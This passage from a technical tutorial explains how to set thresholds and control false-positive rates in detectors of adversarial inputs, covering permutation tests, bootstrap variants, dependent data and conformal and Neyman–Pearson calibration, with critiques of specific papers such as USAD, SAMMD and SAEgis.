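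The error is small for a single test at 5%, but it becomes serious when someone runs many tests at a strict level. Suppose a monitoring system tests 1,000 clean batches a day and, to keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, runs each test at α = 0.00005. With R = 100 and no correction, about ten batches a day would get a p-value of zero and trigger an alarm. With the correction, the system could not raise an alarm until R reached 19,999, which is inconvenient but makes the problem obvious.

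The corrected p-value is slightly too large when the same shuffle can come up twice. For two groups of five and a one-sided test with R = 100, Phipson and Smyth calculate that b = 4 corresponds to an exact p-value of 0.0475, compared with 0.0495 from the formula. With 50 images in each group, the difference is negligible.

Papers on adversarial example detection differ on whether to count the observed statistic along with the shuffled ones. In their main text, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the plain 95% quantile of the R shuffled statistics, which gives a true level of nearly 6/101 with the 100 shuffles they use. In their appendix, they count the observed statistic as well, which gives 5/101, and this is the version their proof covers. Gao and colleagues describe the early MMD detectors as using the plain quantile, and their own p-value for SAMMD has no "+1" either (though it comes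 from a wild bootstrap, for which the fractions above are not exact). A difference of one percentage point won't explain a large gap between two detectors, but it is about as large as the differences in FPR that people look for when they check calibration, and correcting it takes no extra computation.

### Ties

Ties make the test conservative, as long as b counts shuffled statistics that equal T₀ as well as those that exceed it. If a broken feature extractor returned the same features for every image, all the statistics would be equal, and counting only the larger ones would give p = 1/(R + 1) instead of p = 1, raising an alarm on every batch. Rounding errors can have a similar but milder effect by breaking ties, because the same numbers may be summed in a different order when two shuffles produce the same split. A small tolerance in the comparison prevents this.

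Adding a random decision at the boundary removes the test's conservatism and makes its level exactly α. With R = 100 and no ties, the test would always reject for b up to 4 and would reject with probability 0.05 for b = 5, so the level is 5.05/101, or exactly 5%. For {1, 2, 3} against {7, 8, 9}, the same rule rejects with probability 1/2. Hemerik and Goeman point out that the shuffles already make the test random, but that an extra random decision makes it less reproducible. The extra decision makes sense in a simulation study, but an operator who has to explain an alarm would probably prefer the test without it, at a level of 4.95%.

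### How many shuffles to use

Using a small number of permutations, R, does not raise the FPR if the p-value includes the "+1"; it only lowers the detection rate, as Phipson and Smyth note. At α = 0.05, R must be at least 19, and with R = 19 the test raises an alarm only if T₀ exceeds every shuffled statistic.

However, a small R does make individual verdicts unstable. When the p-value from all possible shuffles is 0.05, the estimate from R = 100 has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 0.022. Two people who run the same test on the same batch with different random seeds can easily get 0.03 and 0.07. The table shows how often a batch would trigger an alarm at the 5% level, over many seeds:

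| Shuffles R | Standard error near p = 0.05 | Alarms if the full p-value is 0.04 | Alarms if the full p-value is 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.022 | 63% | 28% |
| 999 | 0.007 | 93% | 8% |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

So R = 100 is reasonable for estimating a detection rate over 1,000 batches, as Zhou and colleagues do, because the noise from the seeds mostly averages out. But it is a poor choice for deciding what to do about one batch. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses 1,999 shuffles for one of its comparison tests, which seems a better default.

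Some earlier proofs that permutation tests keep a good detection rate required the number of shuffles, R, to be at least (8/α²) log(4/β), where β is the acceptable share of missed attacks. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, that is about 9,600 shuffles. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) proves a guarantee that applies from R = 19 upwards and becomes stronger as R grows. Neither result covers how stable a single verdict is.

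For small batches there is little reason to use fewer shuffles. The program needs to compute the similarity between each pair of images only once, and every shuffle adds up the same stored numbers in different groups. USAD's PCD component takes a lot of computation because it needs 200 noisy copies of each image, but shuffling doesn't repeat that work. With 100 images in the pool, 9,999 shuffles take on the order of 100 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds at most.

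### How reusing data breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the statistic is a fixed formula. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the tester has to choose this formula before observing the data. People break this rule when they tune a kernel on the batch they are about to test.

In an extreme case, a kernel is flexible enough to memorise which images are in the reference set and which are in the query batch. It gives a similarity of 1 to any two images in the same group and 0 to any two in different groups, so the estimated squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, whatever the images show. Shuffling the labels while keeping that kernel mixes the groups, so practically every shuffled statistic is smaller than 2. The p-value is then 1/(R + 1), and the test flags every clean batch.

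Milder tuning inflates the FPR less. Suppose someone tries ten kernel settings and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If the ten results were independent, the FPR would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, results from neighbouring settings are strongly correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

In SAMMD, Gao and colleagues avoid this by splitting both the reference set and the query batch into a training part and a test part. They adjust the kernel on the training parts to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, which approximately maximises the detection rate. Then they compute the statistic and its threshold on the test parts alone. Because the kernel doesn't depend on the test parts, the guarantee for the chosen calibration method still applies.

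If half the images go to training the kernel, a query batch of 50 leaves only 25 for the test, and the verdict may depend on which 25. But training adapts the kernel to whatever attack is in the batch. Gao and colleagues also see a security benefit, since an attacker cannot know in advance which kernel the test will use.

One way to use all the data is to repeat the entire tuning procedure inside every shuffle. Tuning the kernel and then computing the MMD is itself a fixed formula, and if every shuffle gets its own best kernel, the observed arrangement no longer has an unfair advantage. This requires tuning R + 1 times, which is fine for choosing among ten settings but usually too slow for training a neural network.

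Another option is to choose the kernel without looking at the labels. A popular rule sets the kernel's width to the median distance between items. If the rule uses the whole pool, every shuffle gives the same median and the proof still holds. The proof does not cover applying the rule only to the reference set used in the test, because shuffling would change the median.

### The condition in USAD's proof

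USAD shows how easily this can slip into a careful paper. Its statistic is

$$T = t^{\top}\, \hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\, t, \qquad t = (\mathrm{VD}, \mathrm{PCD})$$

where the 2 × 2 matrix Σ̂ describes how much VD and PCD vary on clean data and how strongly they move together. Theorem 1 in the paper limits the FPR to α for VD, PCD and USAD alike under permutation calibration. The proof is the ranking argument above plus, for USAD, the condition mentioned earlier: Σ̂ has to come from clean data independent of the samples under test.

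In the main text, however, Zhou and colleagues say they estimate Σ̂ from the clean examples X, which is also their symbol for the test's reference set, and keep it fixed through all the shuffles. If the two sets are the same, only the observed arrangement uses weights estimated from its own reference set, because each shuffle changes the reference set but keeps the original weights. The R + 1 statistics are then not exchangeable, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

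The description can't be quite literal, though, because the reference set has only n images. To estimate Σ̂, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly draw two non-overlapping groups of sizes n and m from the clean examples, which takes at least n + m images, so they must have used a larger clean pool. It matters whether that pool also included the tested reference images.

Even if some of the clean images used to estimate Σ̂ were also reference examples, the effect is probably small. Multiplying Σ̂ by a constant doesn't change any verdict, so only two numbers in the matrix matter, and the estimates come from many resamples. USAD flagged 3.8% of clean batches of 50 in the experiments, which doesn't suggest an inflated FPR. But without the independence condition, the 5% limit for USAD is supported only by that measurement, not by a proof. Users can restore the proof by setting aside some clean images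 for Σ̂ and never using them as reference examples. Anything else fitted to clean data needs the same separation, including the kernel widths, which Zhou and colleagues also set from clean features.

### Tests that combine several kernels

A single kernel may not detect the relevant difference, and splitting the data to choose a kernel lowers the detection rate. MMDAgg, a test by Schrab and colleagues, uses several kernels on all the data and corrects for multiple testing.

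The simplest correction would divide α among the kernels. With ten kernels and α = 5%, each would be tested at a level of 0.5%, and the test would raise an alarm if any of them rejected. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below α, but it is stricter than necessary because kernels with similar widths tend to reject the same batches. MMDAgg gives each kernel s a weight w_s, with the weights summing to at most 1, and tests kernel s at level u × w_s. It then searches for the largest u at which the chance that any kernel rejects a clean batch is at most α. Setting u = α gives the simple correction. If ten equally weighted kernels always rejected the same batches, u could rise to 0.5, and each kernel could use the full 5%.

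Finding u takes extra computation. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, MMDAgg uses one set of 1,999 resamples to find each kernel's thresholds, a separate set of 1,999 to estimate the chance of any rejection, and 50 steps of bisection to find u. With ten kernels, this requires about 40,000 statistics per batch, compared with about 2,000 for one kernel.

MMDAgg limits the FPR at any sample size. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) also credits it with a nearly optimal detection rate for smooth differences between distributions, even when the user doesn't know how smooth they are. That paper develops an alternative version with a faster kind of bootstrap, but its theory holds only as the sample grows large, so it gives little assurance for batches of 10 or 50.

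MMD-FUSE, a related test, merges the results from several kernels into one number with a soft version of the maximum. It can then run an ordinary permutation test on that number.

It is hard to say how much these tests help with adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 against the PGD attack. With ten images per batch, MMDAgg detected 34% of adversarial batches and MMD-FUSE 52%, compared with 29% for SAMMD. With 50 images, one table gives 91% for MMDAgg and 100% for MMD-FUSE, but another reverses these figures for what seem to be the same conditions. One of the tables may have the two labels swapped, so the ranking of the two tests is unclear. They also limited each method to combining two components, to match the two statistics in USAD. This is fair in one sense, but it probably understates what a method designed to combine many kernels can do.

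### Faster permutation

Shuffling takes a lot of computation when samples are large. If the pool holds N items, each shuffle requires adding about N² similarities, so R shuffles take about RN² operations. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reduce this by dividing the pool into s bins of equal size and shuffling whole bins. They add up the similarities between every pair of bins once, and each shuffle then needs only about s² additions. For 10,000 items, 1,000 shuffles and 100 bins, the total drops from about 100 billion operations to about 110 million. Memory falls from N² stored numbers to s².

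The FPR guarantee still holds because bins of exchangeable items are themselves exchangeable. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also use the random decision at the boundary, so their level is exactly α. Unlike an ordinary permutation test, a binned test depends on the order of items within each group. Reference sets sometimes come sorted, for instance with all the cats first, so it is worth randomising the order within each group before forming the bins.

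Binning reduces the number of possible splits. With six bins, three on each side, there are only 20 splits, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10, as in the toy case. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a fixed number of bins is enough for the smallest detectable difference to shrink at the same rate as in the full test as the sample grows. For equal groups, α = 0.05, 80% detection and 999 shuffles, their guarantee requires a little under 100 bins, though fewer may work in practice. A pool of 50 reference images and 50 queries has only 100 items, so binning is mainly useful for reference sets and batches in the thousands.

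## Setting a batch test's threshold by bootstrap, and what dependent data change

Authors often say that they "bootstrapped" a batch test's threshold, but the word can mean any of three procedures. The first draws new groups from the data with replacement. The second shuffles the labels, which is permutation calibration. The third, the wild bootstrap, keeps the groups fixed and multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights. Label shuffling and the wild bootstrap with random signs as weights both keep the FPR at or below α at any sample size. Drawing with replacement and the other kinds of wild bootstrap do so only approximately, and they need enough data for the approximation to be close.

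It isn't always clear which procedure a paper used. Grosse and colleagues define bootstrapping as sampling from the available data with replacement, and ran 10,000 rounds. Gao and colleagues say the same test works by shuffling labels, and call it a "permutation based bootstrap".

### Drawing with replacement

Resampling with replacement pools the reference set and the query batch, then draws a new reference set and a new query batch from the pool, returning each item after it is drawn. An image can therefore appear several times, or in both groups. The ranking argument behind permutation fails because the observed groups together contain every image exactly once, and the resampled groups almost never do.

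In small samples the error can be large. For the groups {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8, 9}, the permutation p-value for the difference in averages was 0.10. Only 1.9% of resamples drawn with replacement have a difference of 6 or more, so the bootstrap test raises an alarm at the 5% level, even though two groups of three from the same continuous distribution fail to overlap 10% of the time.

The bootstrap can also set the threshold too high. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that only identical images count as similar, and all the images are different. The observed MMD estimate is then zero. The resampled groups contain repeats, so their estimates scatter around zero and the threshold ends up above zero, which means the test can never raise an alarm.

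Both errors shrink as the samples grow, but permutation takes about the same amount of work and has a proof, so there is little reason to draw with replacement.

### Random signs swap pairs

The exact form of the wild bootstrap needs a reference set and a query batch of the same size, n. Pair each reference item $x_i$ with a query $y_i$, in an order fixed before the test, and compute for every two pairs

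$$h_{ij} = \big[k(y_i, y_j) + k(x_i, x_j)\big] - \big[k(y_i, x_j) + k(x_i, y_j)\big]$$

The average of $h_{ij}$ over all i ≠ j is the simpler unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. For each round of the bootstrap, give every pair a random sign $s_i$, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and recompute the statistic as

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} s_i s_j h_{ij}$$

A sign of −1 has the same effect as swapping the two members of a pair. With the Gaussian kernel from the earlier hand calculation, the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 4) give h = 0.717. Swapping the second pair to (4, 1) reverses the sign of every similarity in h, so h becomes −0.717. Swapping the first pair as well brings it back to 0.717.

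If the queries are clean and all the items are independent, swapping a query with its reference partner changes no probabilities. The ranking argument then works as it does for shuffled labels, and the FPR is at most α for any n, provided the p-value includes the "+1". *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) explains the link between signs and swaps for a test of models that generate biological sequences. Schrab and colleagues prove the FPR bound for MMDAgg, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, prove it for a test that averages one score per pair. *Compress Then Test* gives the same guarantee and states that the groups must be equal in size.

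That condition is the main drawback, because a query batch of 50 can use only 50 reference images, even if the operator has 5,000. Sign flipping also gives fewer arrangements than full shuffling. Flipping every sign at once leaves the statistic unchanged, so n pairs give at most $2^{n-1}$ different values. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a test at 5% can never raise an alarm. With six pairs, it is 1/32. However, each round takes somewhat less computation than with full shuffling, because it adds up an n × n table instead of one with 2n rows and columns.

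The guarantee also depends on the weights being +1 or −1. A weight of 0.6 doesn't correspond to swapping anything, so a wild bootstrap with normally distributed weights is only approximate, even on independent data.

### Correlated weights for ordered data

Successive frames of a video resemble each other, and shuffling them destroys that resemblance. The shuffled statistics then vary less than the real one, so the threshold is too low. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, deal with this by using weights that are themselves a time series:

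$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\, W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/l}}\; \xi_t$$

The $\xi_t$ and the starting weight are independent standard normal variables. Two weights $t$ steps apart have a correlation of $e^{-t/l}$, so a larger $l$ makes the weights change more slowly.

A simple series $X_t$ with an average of zero shows why this helps. After multiplication by the weights, the covariance between two values t steps apart is

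$$\mathrm{cov}(W_0 X_0,\, W_t X_t) = \mathrm{cov}(X_0, X_t)\, e^{-t/l}$$

The fraction of the dependence that is preserved ranges from none when l is small to nearly all when l is large. The proof therefore lets l grow without limit as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sample size. It also requires dependence to fade with distance and the two series to be independent of each other. It does not bound the FPR for a batch of 50.

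To get a feel for l, consider a two-sided test that compares averages. Suppose successive items in each group have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. This triples the variance of the averages. In large samples, a nominal 5% test would have these FPRs:

| Method | Correlation of successive weights | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label shuffling | – | 26% |
| Weights with l = 0.2 | 0.007 | 26% |
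| Weights with l = 0.5 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Weights with l = 5 | 0.82 | 8% |
| Weights with l = 20 | 0.95 | 6% |

At l = 0.5 or below, the weights do very little to correct for the dependence.

The order of the data also matters, because the weights are correlated between items next to each other in the list. If someone shuffles the frames of a video before running the test, unrelated frames get correlated weights, and even l = 20 won't reproduce the dependence.

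A large l also requires a lot of data. At l = 20, the weights change so slowly that the average of 500 of them varies about as much as the average of 13 independent weights. In a batch of 50, the average varies about as much as that of two independent weights.

Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the method at l = 20 on pairs of samples with the same distribution, so every rejection was a false positive. Some samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which produces random draws that each depend on the last. Others were synthetic sounds whose pattern changed slowly from one period to the next.

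| Samples compared (nominal level 5%) | Permutation | Correlated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent and independent, 500 each | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Independent and Gibbs, 500 each | 52.8% | 5.2% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs, 500 each | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Sounds, 300 and 200 | 97.0% | 14.5% |
| Sounds, 600 and 400 | 96.5% | 12.0% |
| Sounds, 900 and 600 | 99.5% | 11.4% |

Permutation fails badly here even when only one of the two samples is dependent, as when an operator has a reference set of unrelated images and a stream of related queries.

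The correlated weights are much better, but on the sounds their FPR was still more than twice the nominal level with 1,500 sounds in total. The unequal sample sizes there require a version that subtracts the average weight from each weight, and that version also had an FPR of 10% to 11% on the Gibbs samples.

### The dependence experiments of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues brought correlated weights to adversarial example detection. They argue that adversarial examples are probably not independent, and that the permutation tests of Grosse and colleagues and of Carlini and Wagner could therefore be invalid. They built two dependent sets from CIFAR-10 to show this:

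- One set applies FGSM to the training images. The attacked classifier learned from those same images, so each adversarial example depends, through the classifier, on all the others.
- The other set applies Square, an attack that searches at random and needs only the classifier's output scores, four times to each test image. Each image then has four altered versions.

They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure that is zero when two variables are independent. For each set they drew two random, non-overlapping groups of 500 images, computed the HSIC between the groups, and averaged over 100 repeats. A selection of the scores, in the paper's units:

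| Largest change per pixel, ε | FGSM on training images | Square, four versions per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 2.195 | 2.195 |
| 0.0235 | 2.221 | 2.215 |
| 0.0471 | 2.307 | 2.295 |
| 0.0784 | 2.481 | 2.500 |

The higher scores are doubtful evidence of the stronger dependence that Gao and colleagues infer from them. HSIC measures dependence between paired items, and two random groups have no natural pairing. Even in the Square set, the chance that at least one of the 500 pairs contains two versions of the same image is only about 4%.

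The FGSM scores probably measure the size of the perturbations rather than dependence between the images. The paper's HSIC formula includes comparisons of each item with itself, so its average on independent data is slightly above zero and rises as the images get farther apart. Adding a perturbation of size ε to every pixel increases the average squared distance between images roughly in proportion to ε². The scores follow this pattern closely, with a relative increase over the clean score of between 19 and 23 times ε² at all eight perturbation sizes.

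The second experiment measured the type I error of an MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel. The error was above the nominal 5% on both sets with permutation, but fell to about 5% with the wild bootstrap.

Gao and colleagues describe the error as occurring "within" the adversarial data, so the test apparently compared adversarial examples with other adversarial examples. A rejection counts as an error there because both samples come from the same attack. This differs from a false alarm on clean data, which they plot as a separate line.

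The result is puzzling even on its own terms. If the two samples were drawn at random from one pool, as they were for the HSIC scores, permutation should have given the correct false-positive rate, because a random split makes the labels interchangeable however strongly the items in the pool depend on one another. An inflated error would have to come from something else, such as generating the two samples separately.

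The repair is hard to explain too. For SAMMD, they tried eight values of l between 0.1 and 20 and kept 0.2, which gave the type I error closest to 5% on clean data. At that value, successive weights have a correlation of 0.007. If they also used it in this experiment, the weights were practically independent and couldn't have reproduced any dependence in the data.

### Two versions of the resampling formula

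There is also a discrepancy in how Gao and colleagues print the wild bootstrap. Their algorithm generates one series of weights for the reference set and an independent one for the query batch, and computes

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\, \tilde{W}^X_i\, \tilde{W}^Y_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the same quantity as $h_{ij}$ above and the tilde means that the average weight has been subtracted. Chwialkowski and colleagues match the weights to the items instead. The similarity of two reference items gets two reference weights, the similarity of two queries gets two query weights, and only a similarity across the groups gets one of each. The appendix of Gao and colleagues prints this second version.

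Because $H_{ij}$ equals $H_{ji}$, every comparison between two pairs appears twice in the sum. Matched weights give both copies the same multiplier, but the algorithm's weights give them independent multipliers, so the copies partly cancel and the variance from the terms with i ≠ j is halved. If the statistic is roughly normal, the threshold is then about 29% too low, and a nominal 5% test flags about 12% of clean batches.

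The algorithm's sum also includes the terms with i = j, which push the threshold back up, but with 500 images per group those terms would have to be about 22 times as large as the others to offset the drop.

The clean rejection rates that Gao and colleagues report for SAMMD, about 5% on both SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, show no such inflation. Their program probably follows the appendix. A new program should do the same, and should put a plus before the query-query term of the MMD. The original paper, by Chwialkowski and colleagues, prints a minus there, which is almost certainly a misprint. Gao and colleagues print the plus.

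### Dependent attacks do not cause false alarms

Even strong dependence among adversarial examples has no effect on the FPR, because a false positive can only happen when every query is clean. Gao and colleagues assume in their problem statement that clean queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference set, and under that assumption permutation limits the FPR at any sample size. If an attacker sends 50 versions of one image, the batch isn't clean, so an alarm on it is correct.

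So the charge that the 2017 permutation tests were invalid doesn't follow. Their low detection rate against strong attacks is a different problem. Zhou and colleagues returned to plain permutation in 2026, and one of them, Feng Liu, also co-wrote the paper by Gao and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues have reason to care about dependence among attacks, because they assume that the defender knows nothing about how the incoming data arose, and they want a rejection to mean that the distributions differ, not merely that the items depend on one another. This matters when someone compares two suspicious batches to find out whether the same attack produced both. A permutation test could then reject only because each batch contains many versions of a few images.

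Dependence also affects the detection rate. Fifty versions of one image give the test less information than 50 separate adversarial examples, and whether the test detects them depends heavily on which image the attacker started from. In Gao and colleagues' theory, dependence multiplies the standard deviation of the statistic under attack by a factor $C_1$. They leave this factor out when they tune the kernel because it has an upper bound. But the factor can differ between kernels, so the kernel they choose may not be the best for dependent attacks.

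### Dependent clean traffic does

Clean queries often depend on each other. A camera sends successive frames, people upload the same photo twice, and one user may send 20 pictures of the same dog. This dependence breaks the assumption behind permutation.

Suppose a clean batch of 50 images comes from ten users who each send five nearly identical pictures, and the reference set has 50 unrelated images. The batch contains only about as much information as ten independent images, but permutation treats all 50 as independent. For a test that compares averages, this raises the FPR from a nominal 5% to about 26%. With a larger reference set, the FPR rises towards 38%, because the reference set's own random variation shrinks and the excess variation in the query batch makes up more of the total.

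An operator could reasonably find such an alarm useful if clean users rarely send near-duplicates, since a burst of them would then be unusual and some attacks look like that. If clean users send them often, the test mostly detects ordinary behaviour.

Experiments on standard datasets won't reveal the problem because researchers usually draw clean batches at random from a collection of separate photographs, which makes the queries close to independent. Zhou and colleagues' proof for their tests also assumes independent queries, although they suggest running the tests on a live stream.

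Sliding windows create dependence between tests even when the queries are independent. If a window of 50 advances by one query at a time, 10,000 clean queries give 9,951 tests, compared with 200 for non-overlapping windows. Each test still has a 5% FPR, but the expected number of alarms rises from ten to about 500. Most of them come in bursts, because neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 queries.

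### Shuffling whole blocks

When clean queries come in natural groups, such as users or video clips, block permutation can shuffle the groups while keeping the contents of each together. The ranking argument applies to groups as it does to single images, provided the groups are exchangeable. Images within a group can depend on each other in any way.

The reference set has to contain the same kind of groups as the queries. If the queries are video clips, the reference set should consist of whole clips from the same sort of source, preferably of the same length. Unrelated photographs won't work, because a set of them is not interchangeable with a clip, even when each frame of the clip looks like a typical photograph.

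Whether the test can raise an alarm depends on the number of groups. At the 5% level, an MMD test needs at least four clips on each side, however many frames the clips contain, just as it needs at least four single items on each side. The bins that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use to speed up permutation can also serve as blocks if each bin holds exactly one group.

The wild bootstrap has a similar version, in which everything in a group gets the same weight. *Continuous-time learning of probability distributions* (2026) uses it in a digital trial of young children with type 1 diabetes. Each child gets one random sign for all their measurements, so the test doesn't treat repeated measurements as independent. The analysis then subtracts the average sign within each arm of the trial, so the weights no longer correspond to swaps and the result is approximate. The test would keep its exact guarantee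 if there were equal numbers of equal-sized groups, paired up and given random signs without this subtraction.

A continuous stream has no natural groups. Cutting it into long blocks helps, but frames on either side of a cut still resemble each other, so the guarantee is again approximate. Leaving a gap between blocks reduces the problem but discards some data.

### Which procedure to use

The choice should depend on how clean queries arrive, since only clean queries can cause false alarms.

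| Clean queries | Procedure | Limit on the FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Permutation | Holds at any sample size |
| Independent, same number as reference items | Permutation, or random signs to save computation | Holds at any sample size |
| In groups, with a reference set of similar groups | Block permutation | Holds for any number of groups, but alarms at 5% need at least four per side |
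| One long ordered stream, many hundreds of items | Correlated weights, data in original order | Approximate, and often exceeded |

For correlated weights, l should be set using separate clean streams kept in their original order, because independent clean images can't show how long the dependence lasts. None of these methods works well for small batches from a continuous stream.

Sometimes the operator has grouped queries but only a reference set of unrelated images. An ordinary permutation test is still usable if the operator tests one random item per group and those items have the same distribution as the reference images. For video, this discards little information, since neighbouring frames are nearly the same. The loss can be serious when queries are grouped by user, because an attacker who sends 50 adversarial images from one account would contribute only one of them to the test.

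## Setting the threshold of a detector that judges one input at a time

A per-input detector usually runs with one fixed threshold. The standard way to set it is to score a calibration set of clean examples and use the (1 − α) quantile, which is the value that a fraction α of the scores exceed. With 1,000 clean scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, which 50 scores exceed. This method needs no adversarial examples and works for any detector that gives more suspicious inputs higher scores.

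The threshold depends on which clean examples happen to be in the calibration set, so the FPR on new inputs can be above or below the target α.

### The quantile rule in SAEgis

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It keeps the 256 features that respond much more strongly to a set of 100 adversarial images than to 800 clean ones. The model divides each image into patches, and SAEgis scores the image by the average number of these features active per patch.

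For a target FPR of α = 2%, the threshold is the 98% quantile of the scores of 100 other clean images. According to the paper, this ensures that "at most an α fraction of clean samples" are flagged. That is true of the 100 images used to set the threshold, since only two of them score above it, but only approximately true of new clean images.

The 100 sorted calibration scores leave 101 gaps, counting the two open ends, and a new clean score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Three of the gaps lie above the 98th smallest score. The average FPR on new images is therefore 3/101, or 2.97%, which is about half as high again as the target. (Software often interpolates between neighbouring scores, which changes this very little.)

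### Conformal p-values

Counting the new input along with the calibration examples corrects this bias. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the resulting p-value. For calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new input with score s, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

where # means "the number of". The detector flags the input if p ≤ α. The "+1" does the same job as in a permutation test, and the same ranking argument limits the average FPR to α if clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples.

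The conformal rule flags scores above the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For SAEgis, this would move the threshold from the 98th smallest score to the 99th and lower the average FPR from 2.97% to 1.98%. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 950th smallest score to the 951st, and the average FPR falls from 5.09% to 5.00%. The correction therefore matters mainly when the calibration set is small or the target is strict.

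### How much the achieved FPR varies

The conformal rule gives the right FPR on average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one. The FPR of the threshold set from it follows a known distribution if the scores are continuous and the clean examples are independent draws from one distribution.

For each calibration score, consider the share of all possible clean inputs that would score higher. These n shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The conformal threshold is the ℓ-th largest calibration score, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down, so its FPR is the ℓ-th smallest of the n shares. For that value to equal u, ℓ − 1 shares must lie below u, one must lie at u, and the other n − ℓ must lie above it. The density is therefore proportional to $u^{\ell-1}(1-u)^{n-\ell}$, which is a Beta distribution:

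$$\text{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell)$$

The FPR's distribution across calibration sets has mean μ = ℓ/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2)). With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, it is Beta(50, 951), with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give an FPR between 3.7% and 6.4%.

| Calibration images | Rule and target | Mean FPR | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that the FPR exceeds the target |
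| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Plain quantile, 2% | 3.0% | 1.7 | 68% |
| 100 | Conformal, 2% | 2.0% | 1.4 | 40% |
| 100 | Conformal, 5% | 5.0% | 2.1 | 44% |
| 1,000 | Conformal, 5% | 5.0% | 0.69 | 48% |
| 1,000 | Conformal, 1% | 1.0% | 0.31 | 46% |
| 10,000 | Conformal, 5% | 5.0% | 0.22 | 49% |

The top row is the SAEgis setting. There, 95% of calibration sets give an FPR between 0.6% and 7.0%.

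As Bates and colleagues point out, the spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). Matching the relative precision that 1,000 images give at 5% takes 5,000 images at 1% and 50,000 at 0.1%.

### A guarantee on average, or for most calibration sets

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. If 1,000 teams each calibrate the same detector on their own 1,000 clean images, their FPRs will average 5%, but about 480 of the teams will have an FPR above 5%. Each team's FPR stays the same until it recalibrates.

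Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed the same thing by simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points, about half of them from the class that corresponds to clean inputs here. For each data set they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean-class points. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

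A stronger kind of guarantee requires that

$$\Pr(\text{FPR} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With α = δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets must give an FPR of 5% or less. An operator who has promised someone a limit on false alarms needs this version. Someone who only wants an FPR near 5% probably doesn't, because the stronger guarantee requires a stricter threshold.

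### The Neyman–Pearson rule

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a rule from Tong, Feng and Li to get this guarantee for an adversarial example detector. The rule is named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, whose approach to testing limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. It sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the score with rank

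$$k = \min\left\{ r : \sum_{i=r}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \le \delta \right\}$$

To see why the rule works, let q be the score that exactly a fraction α of all clean inputs exceed. The FPR is above α only if the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score, is below q. This happens only if at least k of the n calibration scores are below q. Each score is below q independently with probability 1 − α, so the sum is the probability that at least k of them are. The rule picks the lowest k for which this probability is at most δ.

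For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the sum is 6.0% at rank 961 and 4.4% at rank 962, so the threshold is the 962nd smallest score. This leaves 38 calibration scores above the threshold, compared with 49 under the conformal rule. The average FPR is 39/1,001, or 3.9%.

The higher threshold lowers the detection rate. Detector A from the earlier worked example catches 64% of attacks at an FPR of exactly 5%. The last column below gives its detection rate at the average FPR for each calibration set size:

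| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Calibration scores above it | Average FPR | Detection rate of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 2.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 38 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 9,537 | 463 | 4.6% | 63% |

With 1,000 images the guarantee costs about five percentage points of detection, and with 10,000 it costs about one.

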